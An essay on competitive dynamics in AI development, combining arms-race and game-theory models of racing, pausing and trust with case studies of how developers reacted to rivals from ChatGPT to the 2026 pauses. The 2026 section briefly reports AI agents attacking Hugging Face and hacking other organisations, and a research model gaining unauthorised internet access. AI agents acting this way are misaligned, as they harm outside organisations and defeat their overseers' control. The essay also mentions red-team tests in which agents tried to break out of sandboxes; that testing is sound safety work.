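A new competitor usually sets off a series of responses. An incumbent speeds up a little, the entrant notices and speeds up too, and each keeps reacting to the other. How much they end up speeding up depends on how strongly they react and how much they can see of one another's work, which is often very little until a company releases a model.

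### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and pacifist who also pioneered modern weather forecasting, modelled an arms race as an exchange of this kind. PRIO's *Lewis F Richardson*, a blog post from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, describes a country's response as a balance between the threat of its rival's weapons and the burden of its own. If x and y are the two countries' stocks of weapons, they change at these rates:

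- dx/dt = ky − ax + g
- dy/dt = kx − ay + g

The coefficient k measures how strongly a country reacts to its rival's weapons, and the coefficient a measures how much its own weapons burden it. The constant g is a motive to arm that doesn't depend on the rival's weapons, such as an old grievance.

A country's stock stops changing when x = (ky + g)/a. This reaction function slopes up, so weapons are strategic complements. Two identical countries settle at g/(a − k) each if k is less than a. If k is greater than a, each reply is larger than the move that provoked it, and both stocks grow without limit. Countries with different coefficients settle if the product of their reaction coefficients (k) is smaller than the product of their burdens (a).

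Suppose that n identical parties each react to the combined stock of all the others. They settle only if (n − 1)k is less than a, and each then holds g/(a − (n − 1)k). With k = 0.4, a = 1 and g = 1, entry has a dramatic effect:

| Parties | Each party's final stock | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 4 | Never settles | Never settles |

The incumbents take a long time to respond fully. If two parties have settled at 1.67 and a third arrives with nothing, the first two don't react initially because there is nothing to react to. They reach 1.95 after one unit of time, 3.6 after five and 4.5 after ten, so a measurement after one unit would capture less than a tenth of their full response.

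The effect of entry also depends on whether the entrant reacts to the others. If the third party builds a stock of 1 and stays there whatever the others do, the two incumbents each settle at 2.33 instead of 5. A fourth party that did the same would raise the three incumbents from 5 to 7 each, but it would not set off unlimited growth, which only an entrant that keeps reacting can do.

These results depend on each party reacting to the total of its rivals' weapons. If each reacted only to its strongest rival, each would settle at 1.67, however many identical parties there were. AI developers may behave more like this, since a company that wants the best model mainly has to watch whoever is in the lead.

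### Estimates for real arms races

Researchers have tried for decades to measure Richardson's coefficients from military budgets. Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005) report in *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?* that these attempts have generally failed. In their own data, Greek and Turkish military spending moved together over the long run, but not in the way Richardson's equations predict. PRIO's post mentions some evidence that such models fit spending by India and Pakistan.

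Part of the difficulty is that the equations simplify so much. Sheikh and Aslam point out in *Is There an Arms Race Between Pakistan and India?* that the model assumes each country is a single actor and there is only one kind of weapon. It also doesn't specify how to measure weapons or how long a reaction should take, and the coefficients may change from one government to the next. The reflection problem applies too. Greece and Turkey both belong to NATO, so alliance pressure could move their budgets together even if neither was reacting to the other.

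There is therefore no reliable coefficient to borrow for AI, and the results are sensitive to its value. With a coefficient of 0.2 instead of 0.4, five parties would settle at 5 each, and a sixth would make the race escalate without limit. The equations are more useful for showing that a race can stay stable as several competitors enter and then become unstable when one more does.

A deeper objection is that governments in Richardson's model make no choices, so they never consider what a rival would do if they stopped arming. Sola, Spagnolo and Smith (2000), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race*, instead treated the rivalry as a repeated game in which each country chooses high or low military spending. They estimated how likely each country was to make either choice, given both countries' current spending levels.

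At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei both favoured a pause if every competitor joined, but Amodei added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh start from this remark and ask why agreeing to stop is so hard.

### Firms that can see each other stop

In one model, two firms develop a technology at full speed until each decides to stop for good. Progress raises a firm's own profit and lowers its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster can end both firms' profits. The rate at which disasters occur depends only on how advanced the leading firm is. Once both firms have stopped, a disaster can no longer happen, and they keep earning profits.

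A firm deciding whether to continue compares the rate at which progress raises its profit with the rate at which disaster might strike. When the firms are level and the risk has just risen to equal the gain, each would stop if it knew its rival would stop too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if firms can immediately see each other stop, they never develop the technology past this point.

The proof works backwards from the point where one firm stops at the ceiling. The other firm then has no active rival, and continuing would bring it more risk than gain, so it stops too. Each firm can work this out in advance, so it can stop without fear that its rival will race ahead.

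There is also a lower bound on how far the technology advances, which is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. The technology always gets at least this far because a firm has at least as much reason to continue when its rival is more advanced. Between the two bounds, the firms may stop at different times, and the one that stops second ends up ahead.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples shows how far apart the bounds can be. For one set of values they plot, a firm's progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.3 plus the share of the market it doesn't yet have. Two level firms each have half the market, so this rate is 0.8 for both. The hazard after t units of development is 0.2e^(0.4t), which reaches 0.8 when t is 3.5. The upper bound is therefore 3.5, while the lower bound is 1.9.

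Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument for the ceiling works for any number of firms. Adding equal firms to their example, which they solve only for two, gives these ceilings:

| Firms | Ceiling on the technology | Probability of disaster by the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 3 | 3.9 | 85% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 88% |

An entrant raises the ceiling because each firm then has a smaller share of the market and more to win from the others. But most of the damage comes from the first rival, as in Tan's model of preemption. A third or fourth firm adds little, provided all the firms can see one another and would respond sensibly.

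In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the leader's technology, so an entrant that never catches up adds no danger of its own. They suspect that the results would change if a close follower also added to the hazard. A firm that stopped would then make it safer for the others to continue, which might encourage them to race for longer.

The ceiling also depends on the danger ending when development stops. If systems that firms have already built stay dangerous, a firm that stops avoids only the added risk from further development. A severe but constant hazard then can't stop the race, because firms face it whether or not they stop. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level of technology even prolongs the race, because it leaves firms with less future profit to protect.

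### Slow news

AI developers can't immediately see when a rival has stopped development. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a random delay before each firm learns that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls further behind, and the danger continues because its rival is still developing.

If news is slow enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, although others remain in which both firms stop. In a simplified version where the hazard never changes, this happens when the average delay is longer than

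(λ − α + β)/(rα)

where λ is the hazard, α the rate at which a firm's progress raises its own profit, β the rate at which a rival's progress lowers it, and r the discount rate. With the values Fudenberg and Koh use (λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1), the average delay would have to exceed 15 units of time. A racing industry in this example would suffer a disaster after one unit on average.

Slow news alone therefore seems unlikely to cause endless racing between patient firms. It is a much more plausible cause when firms are impatient. If r were 1 instead of 0.1, an average delay of 1.5 units would be enough. A company that needs to impress investors this year may be closer to that case.

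When news travels fast, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, but each would like the other to stop first, so they may overshoot the ceiling while they wait. Fudenberg and Koh show that the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay in news.

A third developer would lengthen the wait. If two rivals notice a stop independently, it takes one and a half times as long on average for both to notice as for either one alone. Each is also unsure whether the other has noticed. These are reasons to expect more trouble with three developers, but the proofs for delayed news cover only two firms, so they don't show how much more.

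### Distrust

Firms may also doubt that their rivals would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh slightly change the simplified model so that each firm might be a "crazy" type that races forever. A rational rival that sincerely believed AI posed no danger would behave the same way.

Their results divide trust, meaning a firm's belief that its rival would stop, into three zones. With the same values as before and an average delay of two units, the formulas give:

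| Probability that the rival is willing to stop | What happens between two firms that are both willing to stop |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | They always race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | They may both stop at once or both race until disaster |
| Above 17% | They probably stop |

In the low zone, a firm that stops would only lose ground, because its rival probably won't stop. In the middle zone, the firms can stop together at an agreed moment, but neither is willing to stop first. In the high zone, stopping first is worth the risk if the other firm seems likely to hold out. Two firms that are willing to stop may still race forever, but the probability is at most 4% if each thinks the other is 50% likely to be willing.

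The boundaries are low because racing is very dangerous in the example. A firm's profits are worth about eight times as much if both firms stop now as if both race, so even a small chance of cooperation is attractive. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, the middle zone disappears, and firms race until disaster unless each believes there is at least about a 38% chance that the other is willing to cooperate.

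Better monitoring can make it harder for firms to stop racing. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news of the rival's actions takes more than 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, the firms can agree to stop together. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, they can't, because each would do better to keep racing until it had proof that the other had stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. Below 0.6 units, a rival would respond so quickly that stopping first becomes worthwhile.

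A new developer is likely to lower trust because it has no record for others to judge, and it is one more firm that might refuse to stop. Assume that stopping is worthwhile only if every rival follows, and that a firm needs a 17% chance of this to justify stopping first. A single rival must then be 17% likely to follow, but two independent rivals must each be about 42% likely. This is a rough extension of the two-firm result, because a third firm would also change the profits, but it suggests that entry is more dangerous for cooperation when trust is already weak. An entrant with an unusually good reputation would do less harm, though even a perfectly trusted one would not make the incumbents trust each other.

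### Slowing down without stopping

Real pauses, including those OpenAI announced in 2026, are seldom permanent. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change their development speed at any time. A safety threshold, the level of capability above which AI becomes dangerous, rises at a constant speed g. Each firm can develop at any speed up to 1, which is faster than g. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm is above the threshold.

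Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns. In one, both firms always race. In the other, called pacing, firms that are level with each other stay at the threshold and advance only as fast as the threshold does. Which pattern can last depends on the hazard above the threshold. If the hazard rises as firms get further ahead of safety, they convert it into the constant hazard that would make racing equally attractive.

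Suppose again that a firm's progress raises its own profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Each firm progresses faster by 1 − g when it races than when it paces, so if both race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both pace. If the hazard is lower than this, racing is worth more than pacing. Either firm can secure that value by racing alone, so no agreement to pace can hold.

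A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. If the hazard exceeds this figure, the leader gains by holding back at the threshold for a while, even against a rival that never slows down, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race at all times. If the hazard is between the two figures, the firms may race or pace, depending on what they expect of each other.

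With α = 2 and β = 0.5, the boundaries are:

| Speed at which safety improves | Racing only, if the hazard is below | Racing or pacing, if the hazard is | Pacing only, if the hazard is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 to 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.4 |

Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less by waiting for it. In the middle region, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. They can sustain pacing if each firm paces as long as the other does and threatens to race forever if the other breaks away.

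This model predicts that an entrant that starts behind will race to catch up, even when the firms will later pace. The leader may slow down or pause until the entrant draws level, so that the two can then advance together with restraint. It would not do this for an entrant that it expected to race forever. In one example in the middle region, a leader that slowed temporarily for such a rival would earn about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing.

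If a reckless entrant overtakes the incumbents, they no longer have any reason for restraint. Only the leader's capability creates danger, so a firm that is behind makes nobody safer by slowing down, and it races until it catches up.

Less obviously, a careful third developer could make pacing possible at lower levels of danger. Suppose it takes as much profit from each incumbent, for each unit of progress, as the incumbents take from each other. If all three race, each firm's profit grows only (1 − g)(α − 2β) faster than if all three pace, because the firms' gains from racing cancel out more. With safety improving at a speed of 0.5, the lowest level of danger at which pacing is possible falls from 0.75 to 0.5. However, the proofs cover only two firms, and a third firm could also break the agreement.

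### Hidden models

Fudenberg and Koh also study a version in which a firm's capability becomes visible, and begins to affect profits and risk, only after a fixed lag. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can then build up a lead before its rival notices. The rival can respond by racing but can't erase the lead.

With the same values, a safety speed of 0.5 and a discount rate of 2, their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive. The table assumes that one unit of time is a year:

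| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | None |
| 0.80 | 2 months |
| 0.85 | 5 months |
| 0.90 | 8 months |
| 0.95 | 15 months |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

Both firms racing is an equilibrium at every lag, so a short lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, could shorten the lag by tracking models before release, if the evaluators' findings reach rivals.

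In the model with distrust, faster news sometimes prevented cooperation, but here a shorter lag always helps. These firms have no doubts about each other's motives and can restart at any time, so neither needs proof that its rival has stopped for good.

An entrant that works in private for two years before its first release would far exceed the finite limits in the table. If one developer in a group can hide its progress for that long, the others have a reason to abandon pacing even if they are all open with one another. A new developer that wanted the group to slow down would therefore have to reveal its progress early, even though it might prefer to hide it from investors and rivals.

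### Misjudging a rival

Developers also act on mistaken beliefs about how good their rivals are. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) draw on earlier work to describe two ways beliefs can affect risk. Work by Stafford and colleagues suggests that a competitor that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety. A competitor that learns it is far behind may concede, which lowers the risk.

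Overestimates can also build on each other. In Richardson's model, a party that thinks its rivals have 50% more weapons than they do behaves as if its reaction coefficient were 0.6 instead of 0.4. If every party makes this mistake, two parties settle at 2.5 each instead of 1.67. Three parties would settle at 5 each with accurate information, but with this mistake they never settle.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, two countries choose between safety and performance, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race. The model adds luck, so the better performer usually wins but not always. How often it wins depends on what Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness. A competitor whose performance is 0.1 higher has a 62% chance of winning when decisiveness is 5 and an 88% chance when it is 20.

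When countries learn how capable their rivals are, those that find they are far apart compete less, while those that find they are close cut safety to gain an edge. If small leads matter a great deal, the danger from close races dominates, and open information is riskier than secrecy. If luck matters more, open information is safer. In one example, the switch happens when decisiveness, which measures how much small leads matter, is about 6.

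The model has only two competitors, but one can extend its formula to a third. Suppose that all of them know they are level and that losing is 90% as bad as a disaster. The safety level each chooses, which is also the probability that the winner's technology works, is then:

| Decisiveness | Two competitors | Three competitors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

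When incumbents are already cutting corners on safety, an entrant that is visibly level with them therefore lowers safety by about a quarter. If the entrant's first release shows that it is far behind, it should have much less effect. Until then, the incumbents have to guess where it stands, and a boastful fundraising announcement could alarm them more than the model the entrant eventually releases.

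Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of guessing with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting about Soviet production. When the United States discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But the United States had more than 1,000 by 1965. Fear of a Soviet lead may explain why it hurried at the start, but not most of the build-up, which came after the mistake was clear.

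The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 is a better example of a visible rival provoking a response. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority, partly because his government underestimated Soviet progress. After the launch he made it urgent, and the United States had its own satellite in orbit within four months.

South Africa, by contrast, built its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and five more by 1990. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, its rivals didn't respond by building their own because they didn't know how far ahead it was. A secretive AI company might likewise avoid provoking incumbents for a while. But it would have to reveal itself to sell anything, and by then it might have caught up with them, which is when its arrival would push them most to cut corners.

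## What AI developers did when a rival appeared

In November 2022 OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT after hearing rumours of a chatbot that Anthropic had built but not released. This is the clearest case in the AI industry of an established developer rushing because of a new competitor. In most other cases, executives said a rival had alarmed them, but many of the launches and budgets that followed were already planned.

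### Anthropic and the launch of ChatGPT

Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research until late 2020, when he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic. According to a Reuters investigation that Inside Retail republished in June 2026, many OpenAI employees saw the departure as a rebuke of Sam Altman's approach. OpenAI lost experienced researchers, but nothing public suggests that it changed its pace. Anthropic took no customers from OpenAI in its first two years because it had no product.

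Amodei has given two reasons for holding back the first version of Claude in 2022. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic waited about six months because it was unsure how safe the new technology was. In a podcast interview described in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), he said the company had feared starting an arms race and called the decision "very commercially expensive". Only the second reason depends on rivals reacting to a release.

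OpenAI sped up the release of its chatbot. Some of its staff were working on a "super-assistant" and others on a separate chat interface, and officials had considered launching an assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. Four people told Reuters that Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot in mid-November 2022 and ordered staff to get a competing product ready as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, about three and a half months before GPT-4.

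Reporting from the time supports part of this story. Roose (2023), in *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, reported that an OpenAI executive told staff in mid-November 2022 to release a chatbot in two weeks. He wrote that some executives feared a rival would launch first but also wanted user feedback to improve GPT-4. The rush is therefore well established, but the claim that Anthropic in particular caused it rests on anonymous sources who spoke more than three years later, when the two companies were racing to go public.

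OpenAI brought forward the release of ChatGPT but did not speed up its research. ChatGPT used a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which OpenAI had finished training in early 2022, and GPT-4 still came out in March 2023. Releasing ChatGPT months earlier mattered because its success changed the plans of much larger companies.

Anthropic's restraint did little to calm OpenAI because OpenAI couldn't see it. A company that hears a rumour about a competitor's chatbot can't tell from the rumour whether the competitor plans to release it. The Star's *New ChatGPT challenger emerges with 'Claude'* (2023) reports that Anthropic opened Claude to businesses in March 2023, after companies including Notion and Quora had tested it for some months.

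Anthropic later stopped trailing its rivals. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, argues that Anthropic's leaders had given staff and investors the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. In March 2024 it launched Claude 3 Opus, which it described as advancing the frontier. Amodei conceded in November 2026 that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but said that Anthropic had several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

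### Google's answer to ChatGPT

ChatGPT made OpenAI, which was seven years old in 2022, a new competitor to Google in answering people's questions. Google's managers declared a "code red". 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT* reports that they moved teams from several departments to new AI products ahead of a conference in May 2023. Bloomberg's sources, cited by The Decoder, described dozens of projects to add generative AI to Google's products and said its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, worked on individual features like a product manager.

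Google also changed its safety reviews. A company presentation obtained by The New York Times described a fast-track process called "Green Lane", which pushed staff who check products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner. Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept in a release. The presentation is the most direct evidence of an AI incumbent loosening its checks because of a competitor, but it describes only what Google intended to do. It isn't known how many days of testing Google saved.

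Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. An advertisement showed Bard making a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, fell about 8% in a day. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said the company would have launched a chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" in any case, according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. He added that Google's internal version had not yet met the company's standards. His account is self-serving, but it fits the evidence that Google already had the technology and released it a few months early.

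Tech Newsday's *Google issues Code Red over Microsoft investment in OpenAI* (2023) ties Google's "code red" to Microsoft's plan to invest $10 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft owned a search engine, Bing, and had the money to add a chatbot to it. The code red began in December 2022, before the investment became public, so ChatGPT alone was enough to start it. But some of Google's urgency in early 2023 was probably a response to Microsoft, an old rival.

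Google also funded a new competitor, putting $300 million into Anthropic in February 2023, according to Mollman (2023), *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger*. An incumbent that owns part of an entrant and rents computing power to it loses less when the entrant succeeds, so Google had a reason to welcome Anthropic even while it was hurrying to catch up with OpenAI.

### xAI

In March 2023, Elon Musk incorporated xAI and signed an open letter asking all AI developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. He announced the company in July, and it released its first model, Grok, in November. xAI said Grok was better than GPT-3.5 but worse than GPT-4.

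The incumbents showed little reaction to xAI. OpenAI had released GPT-4 before Musk announced the company, and Google had merged its two main AI laboratories in April 2023 to catch up with OpenAI. xAI was new and its model was weaker, so they had no obvious reason to change their plans.

The incumbents became more interested in xAI once it had chips. In 2024 xAI built a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia processors, and said the work had taken 122 days. That September, journalists reported that Altman had told Microsoft executives he was worried xAI would soon have more computing power than OpenAI. This fits the idea that incumbents judge how far behind an entrant is by how soon it could catch up, rather than by how good its current model is.

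There is little sign that OpenAI did anything in response to xAI. It was already looking for more computing power than Microsoft could supply, and in January 2025 it announced Stargate, a data-centre project that it said could cost $500 billion. xAI released Grok 3, which was close to the best models of the time, on 17 February 2025. Anthropic released a new model a week later, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 three days after that. The timing of GPT-4.5 is not good evidence of a reaction to Grok 3, because Altman had said on 12 February that GPT-4.5 was weeks away.

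### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering, and it performed nearly as well as o1, OpenAI's best public model at the time. Anyone could download it, and DeepSeek charged about 4% as much as OpenAI did for o1. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had expected.

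Altman said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and promised to bring some releases forward. On 31 January OpenAI launched a cheaper reasoning model, o3-mini, on the schedule Altman had given on 17 January, three days before R1 came out.

DeepSeek's influence is easier to see in OpenAI's prices. OpenAI charged $1.10 per million input tokens (the pieces of words a model reads) for o3-mini, 63% less than for its predecessor and twice DeepSeek's price for R1. Prices for AI models were already falling quickly, so OpenAI would probably have made some of this cut without DeepSeek. OpenAI also gave free ChatGPT users a reasoning model for the first time, which Altman announced three days after R1's release. Soon after the release, Altman said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about openness. In March 2025 he announced that OpenAI would release a language model anyone could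 download, its first since GPT-2 in 2019, and it released two in August.

Meta announced on 24 January that it would spend $60 billion to $65 billion on capital projects in 2025. Google announced on 4 February that it planned to spend $75 billion, up from about $53 billion in 2024. Companies of that size prepare such budgets over months, so neither figure is likely to be a response to a DeepSeek model that was days or weeks old. But journalists reported that Meta set up several teams to study DeepSeek's methods.

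Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that many claims about the threat to American leadership were "greatly overstated". He estimated that DeepSeek had matched American models seven to ten months older. He expected companies to use cheaper training to build better models, not to spend less. But he argued that the release made controls on selling advanced chips to China even more important. An incumbent can ask its government to slow an entrant down, a response that the models of speed and safety effort do not include.

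DeepSeek's Chinese competitors reacted more strongly. In May 2024, after DeepSeek released an earlier model at a very low price, Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97% and Baidu made two of its models free. Because both acted within weeks, they were most likely responding to DeepSeek and the other companies cutting prices that month. The cuts show how incumbents compete for customers, but they aren't evidence about the pace of research.

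### Developers that gave up frontier work

Several companies stopped trying to build leading models. Inflection AI, founded in 2022, had raised $1.3 billion and said in early March 2024 that its latest model performed almost as well as GPT-4. Later that month Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and Inflection turned to selling AI tools to businesses. In June 2024 Amazon hired the leaders of another start-up, Adept. Adept said its original plan would have required it to focus too much on raising money for its own models.

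In Germany, Aleph Alpha moved from building large language models to helping companies and governments use AI. 01.AI, founded in China by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, stopped training the largest models in early 2025 and was soon selling products built on DeepSeek's models. Of these cases, 01.AI is the closest to an incumbent giving way to a stronger newcomer.

The cost of training a leading model was rising several-fold a year and would have driven out small companies even without a new rival, so these exits may not be examples of the discouragement effect, although they resemble it. None of the companies that quit had ever led the field, so their exits are evidence about developers that fall behind, not about how OpenAI or Google responds to an entrant.

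Most of the employees stayed in the industry. Microsoft and Amazon hired them and could give them far more computing power than their old employers could. The total effort going into AI may therefore not fall when a developer leaves the frontier, even though there are fewer competitors.

### OpenAI's reaction to Gemini 3

Established rivals also alarm one another. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and about two weeks later Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*, OpenAI postponed other work, including its advertising plans. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Delays Products Amid Competitive Pressure* names both Google and Anthropic as sources of the pressure.

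Fortune (2025) reported that Altman promised in his memo to release a reasoning model the following week that beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. A model takes months to build, so OpenAI must have begun it before Gemini 3 appeared. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, said the code red had helped but was not the reason for launching that week.

Google in 2022 and OpenAI in 2025 both responded to a rival by moving staff to the threatened product, postponing other projects and releasing something already under development. Google's rival was new to its market, while OpenAI's had been building AI for longer than OpenAI had. The response seems to depend on whether a rival, new or established, threatens the company's main product.

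Established rivals also copy each other's direction. Reuters reported that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, moved researchers to reasoning models around late 2024, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. When Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, became popular in late 2025, OpenAI put more resources into its own, Codex. Moving staff from one kind of research to another doesn't necessarily make a company faster overall, and it can slow the work they leave behind.

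Fortune reported that dozens of OpenAI's top researchers also left during this period for Meta's new Superintelligence Labs or for Thinking Machines, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Losing researchers to an entrant slows an incumbent unless it can replace them, so OpenAI may have sped up less than the alarm in the memo suggests.

### The pauses of 2026

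In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some training, which offers a way to examine the reverse case. If incumbents speed up when a rival does, they should also slow down when a rival pauses.

| When | Developer | What it held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training, for two weeks | Its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| August and September | Anthropic | Some training | Its own AI agents had hacked other organisations |
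| Late September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, until 1 October | A research model had gained limited access to the internet |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | It wanted better security and alignment first; there had been no incident |

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Siegler (2026) then wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the frontier seemed "sort of paused", although the companies had made no formal agreement. Anthropic paused some training two weeks after OpenAI's announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

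OpenAI and Anthropic had each just discovered that its own agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Both also faced a White House plan, which Siegler mentions, to vet frontier models before their wide release. Anthropic would therefore have had reason to pause even if OpenAI had carried on, although the sequence looks like one developer following another. This is the reflection problem again, but here the shared shock is unusually easy to see.

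Anthropic's public call for a slower pace on 12 September gave rivals a clearer signal to answer. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) had reported a day earlier that Altman was already discussing a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Altman endorsed Amodei's call and said that slowing down would have a cost but would be worth it (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026).

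OpenAI paused again later that month, after another incident of its own. It used the time to strengthen its security, partly by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. OpenAI later wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it had acted without knowing what standards its rivals were applying. This is evidence that a developer may slow down without knowing whether others will, at least for days or weeks.

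Google did not visibly slow down. By 18 November it had released four versions of Gemini 4 in seven weeks, the first at about the time OpenAI was restarting its training. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked the newest version third in the world, behind models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That version cost 25% less per token than the previous Gemini model. Kavukcuoglu's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) presented it as frontier-level intelligence at a lower cost.

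Google had been about to release Gemini 4 anyway, so the launch doesn't show that it took advantage of its rivals' pauses. The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* describes the launch as long awaited, after Google had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic. By the end of the summer, Google must have trained the first of the models it released. Its releases show that it didn't hold back finished models in solidarity, but they don't show whether it changed the pace of its research.

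The pauses were also too short to test the reaction well. If a developer slowed by half as much as its rival, a two-week stop by the rival would set the developer back one week, which outsiders couldn't tell apart from an ordinary delay. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October but didn't announce it until 23 October. Any rival that had slowed down in response to the pause would have stayed slow for three weeks after it ended.

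Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model is the most useful case because no incident prompted it. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a large model. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve later models.

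According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during its six-week pause, which would make up some of the lost time. But it also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. Those moves could slow it for longer than six weeks.

Even if Anthropic's rivals react exactly as Gan's model predicts, a gap of this size would hardly affect them. With his inputs, a developer's chance of winning the prize drops from 33% to 31% when it falls six weeks behind two equal rivals. The rivals' gain from another month's head start stays at about 2.5% of their expected payoff. If they pressed on after 30 November, as the model predicts, we would learn little about how they would respond to a rival that stopped for a year.

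OpenAI published its own essay a few hours after Amodei's. The essay proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people, with developers proving they had adequate safeguards before moving to each new level, but it announced no matching delay. OpenAI and Anthropic would both rather act together. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a policy organisation, gives the commercial reason in a quote in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, saying that OpenAI risks being "replaced by Anthropic" if it keeps slowing down while its rivals don't.

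An agreement between AI developers to slow down might break the law, since competitors that agree to produce less can look like a cartel. The Chinese edition of UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制* reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips, disagreed that the industry needed to slow down. Legal concerns might stop developers from matching a rival's pause, so the absence of a matching delay doesn't prove that they didn't want one.

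Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of Amodei's essay, UA.News reports, less than two weeks after the company went public. But a broker began recommending the shares that day, and Anthropic also joined an MSCI stock index, which obliges some funds to buy. The rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but it does suggest that a company can afford a short one.

### Progress across the whole industry

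If new competitors make existing developers move faster, the industry should speed up after they enter, and at first sight it did. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. Its paper *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, compared with about 8 points a year before.

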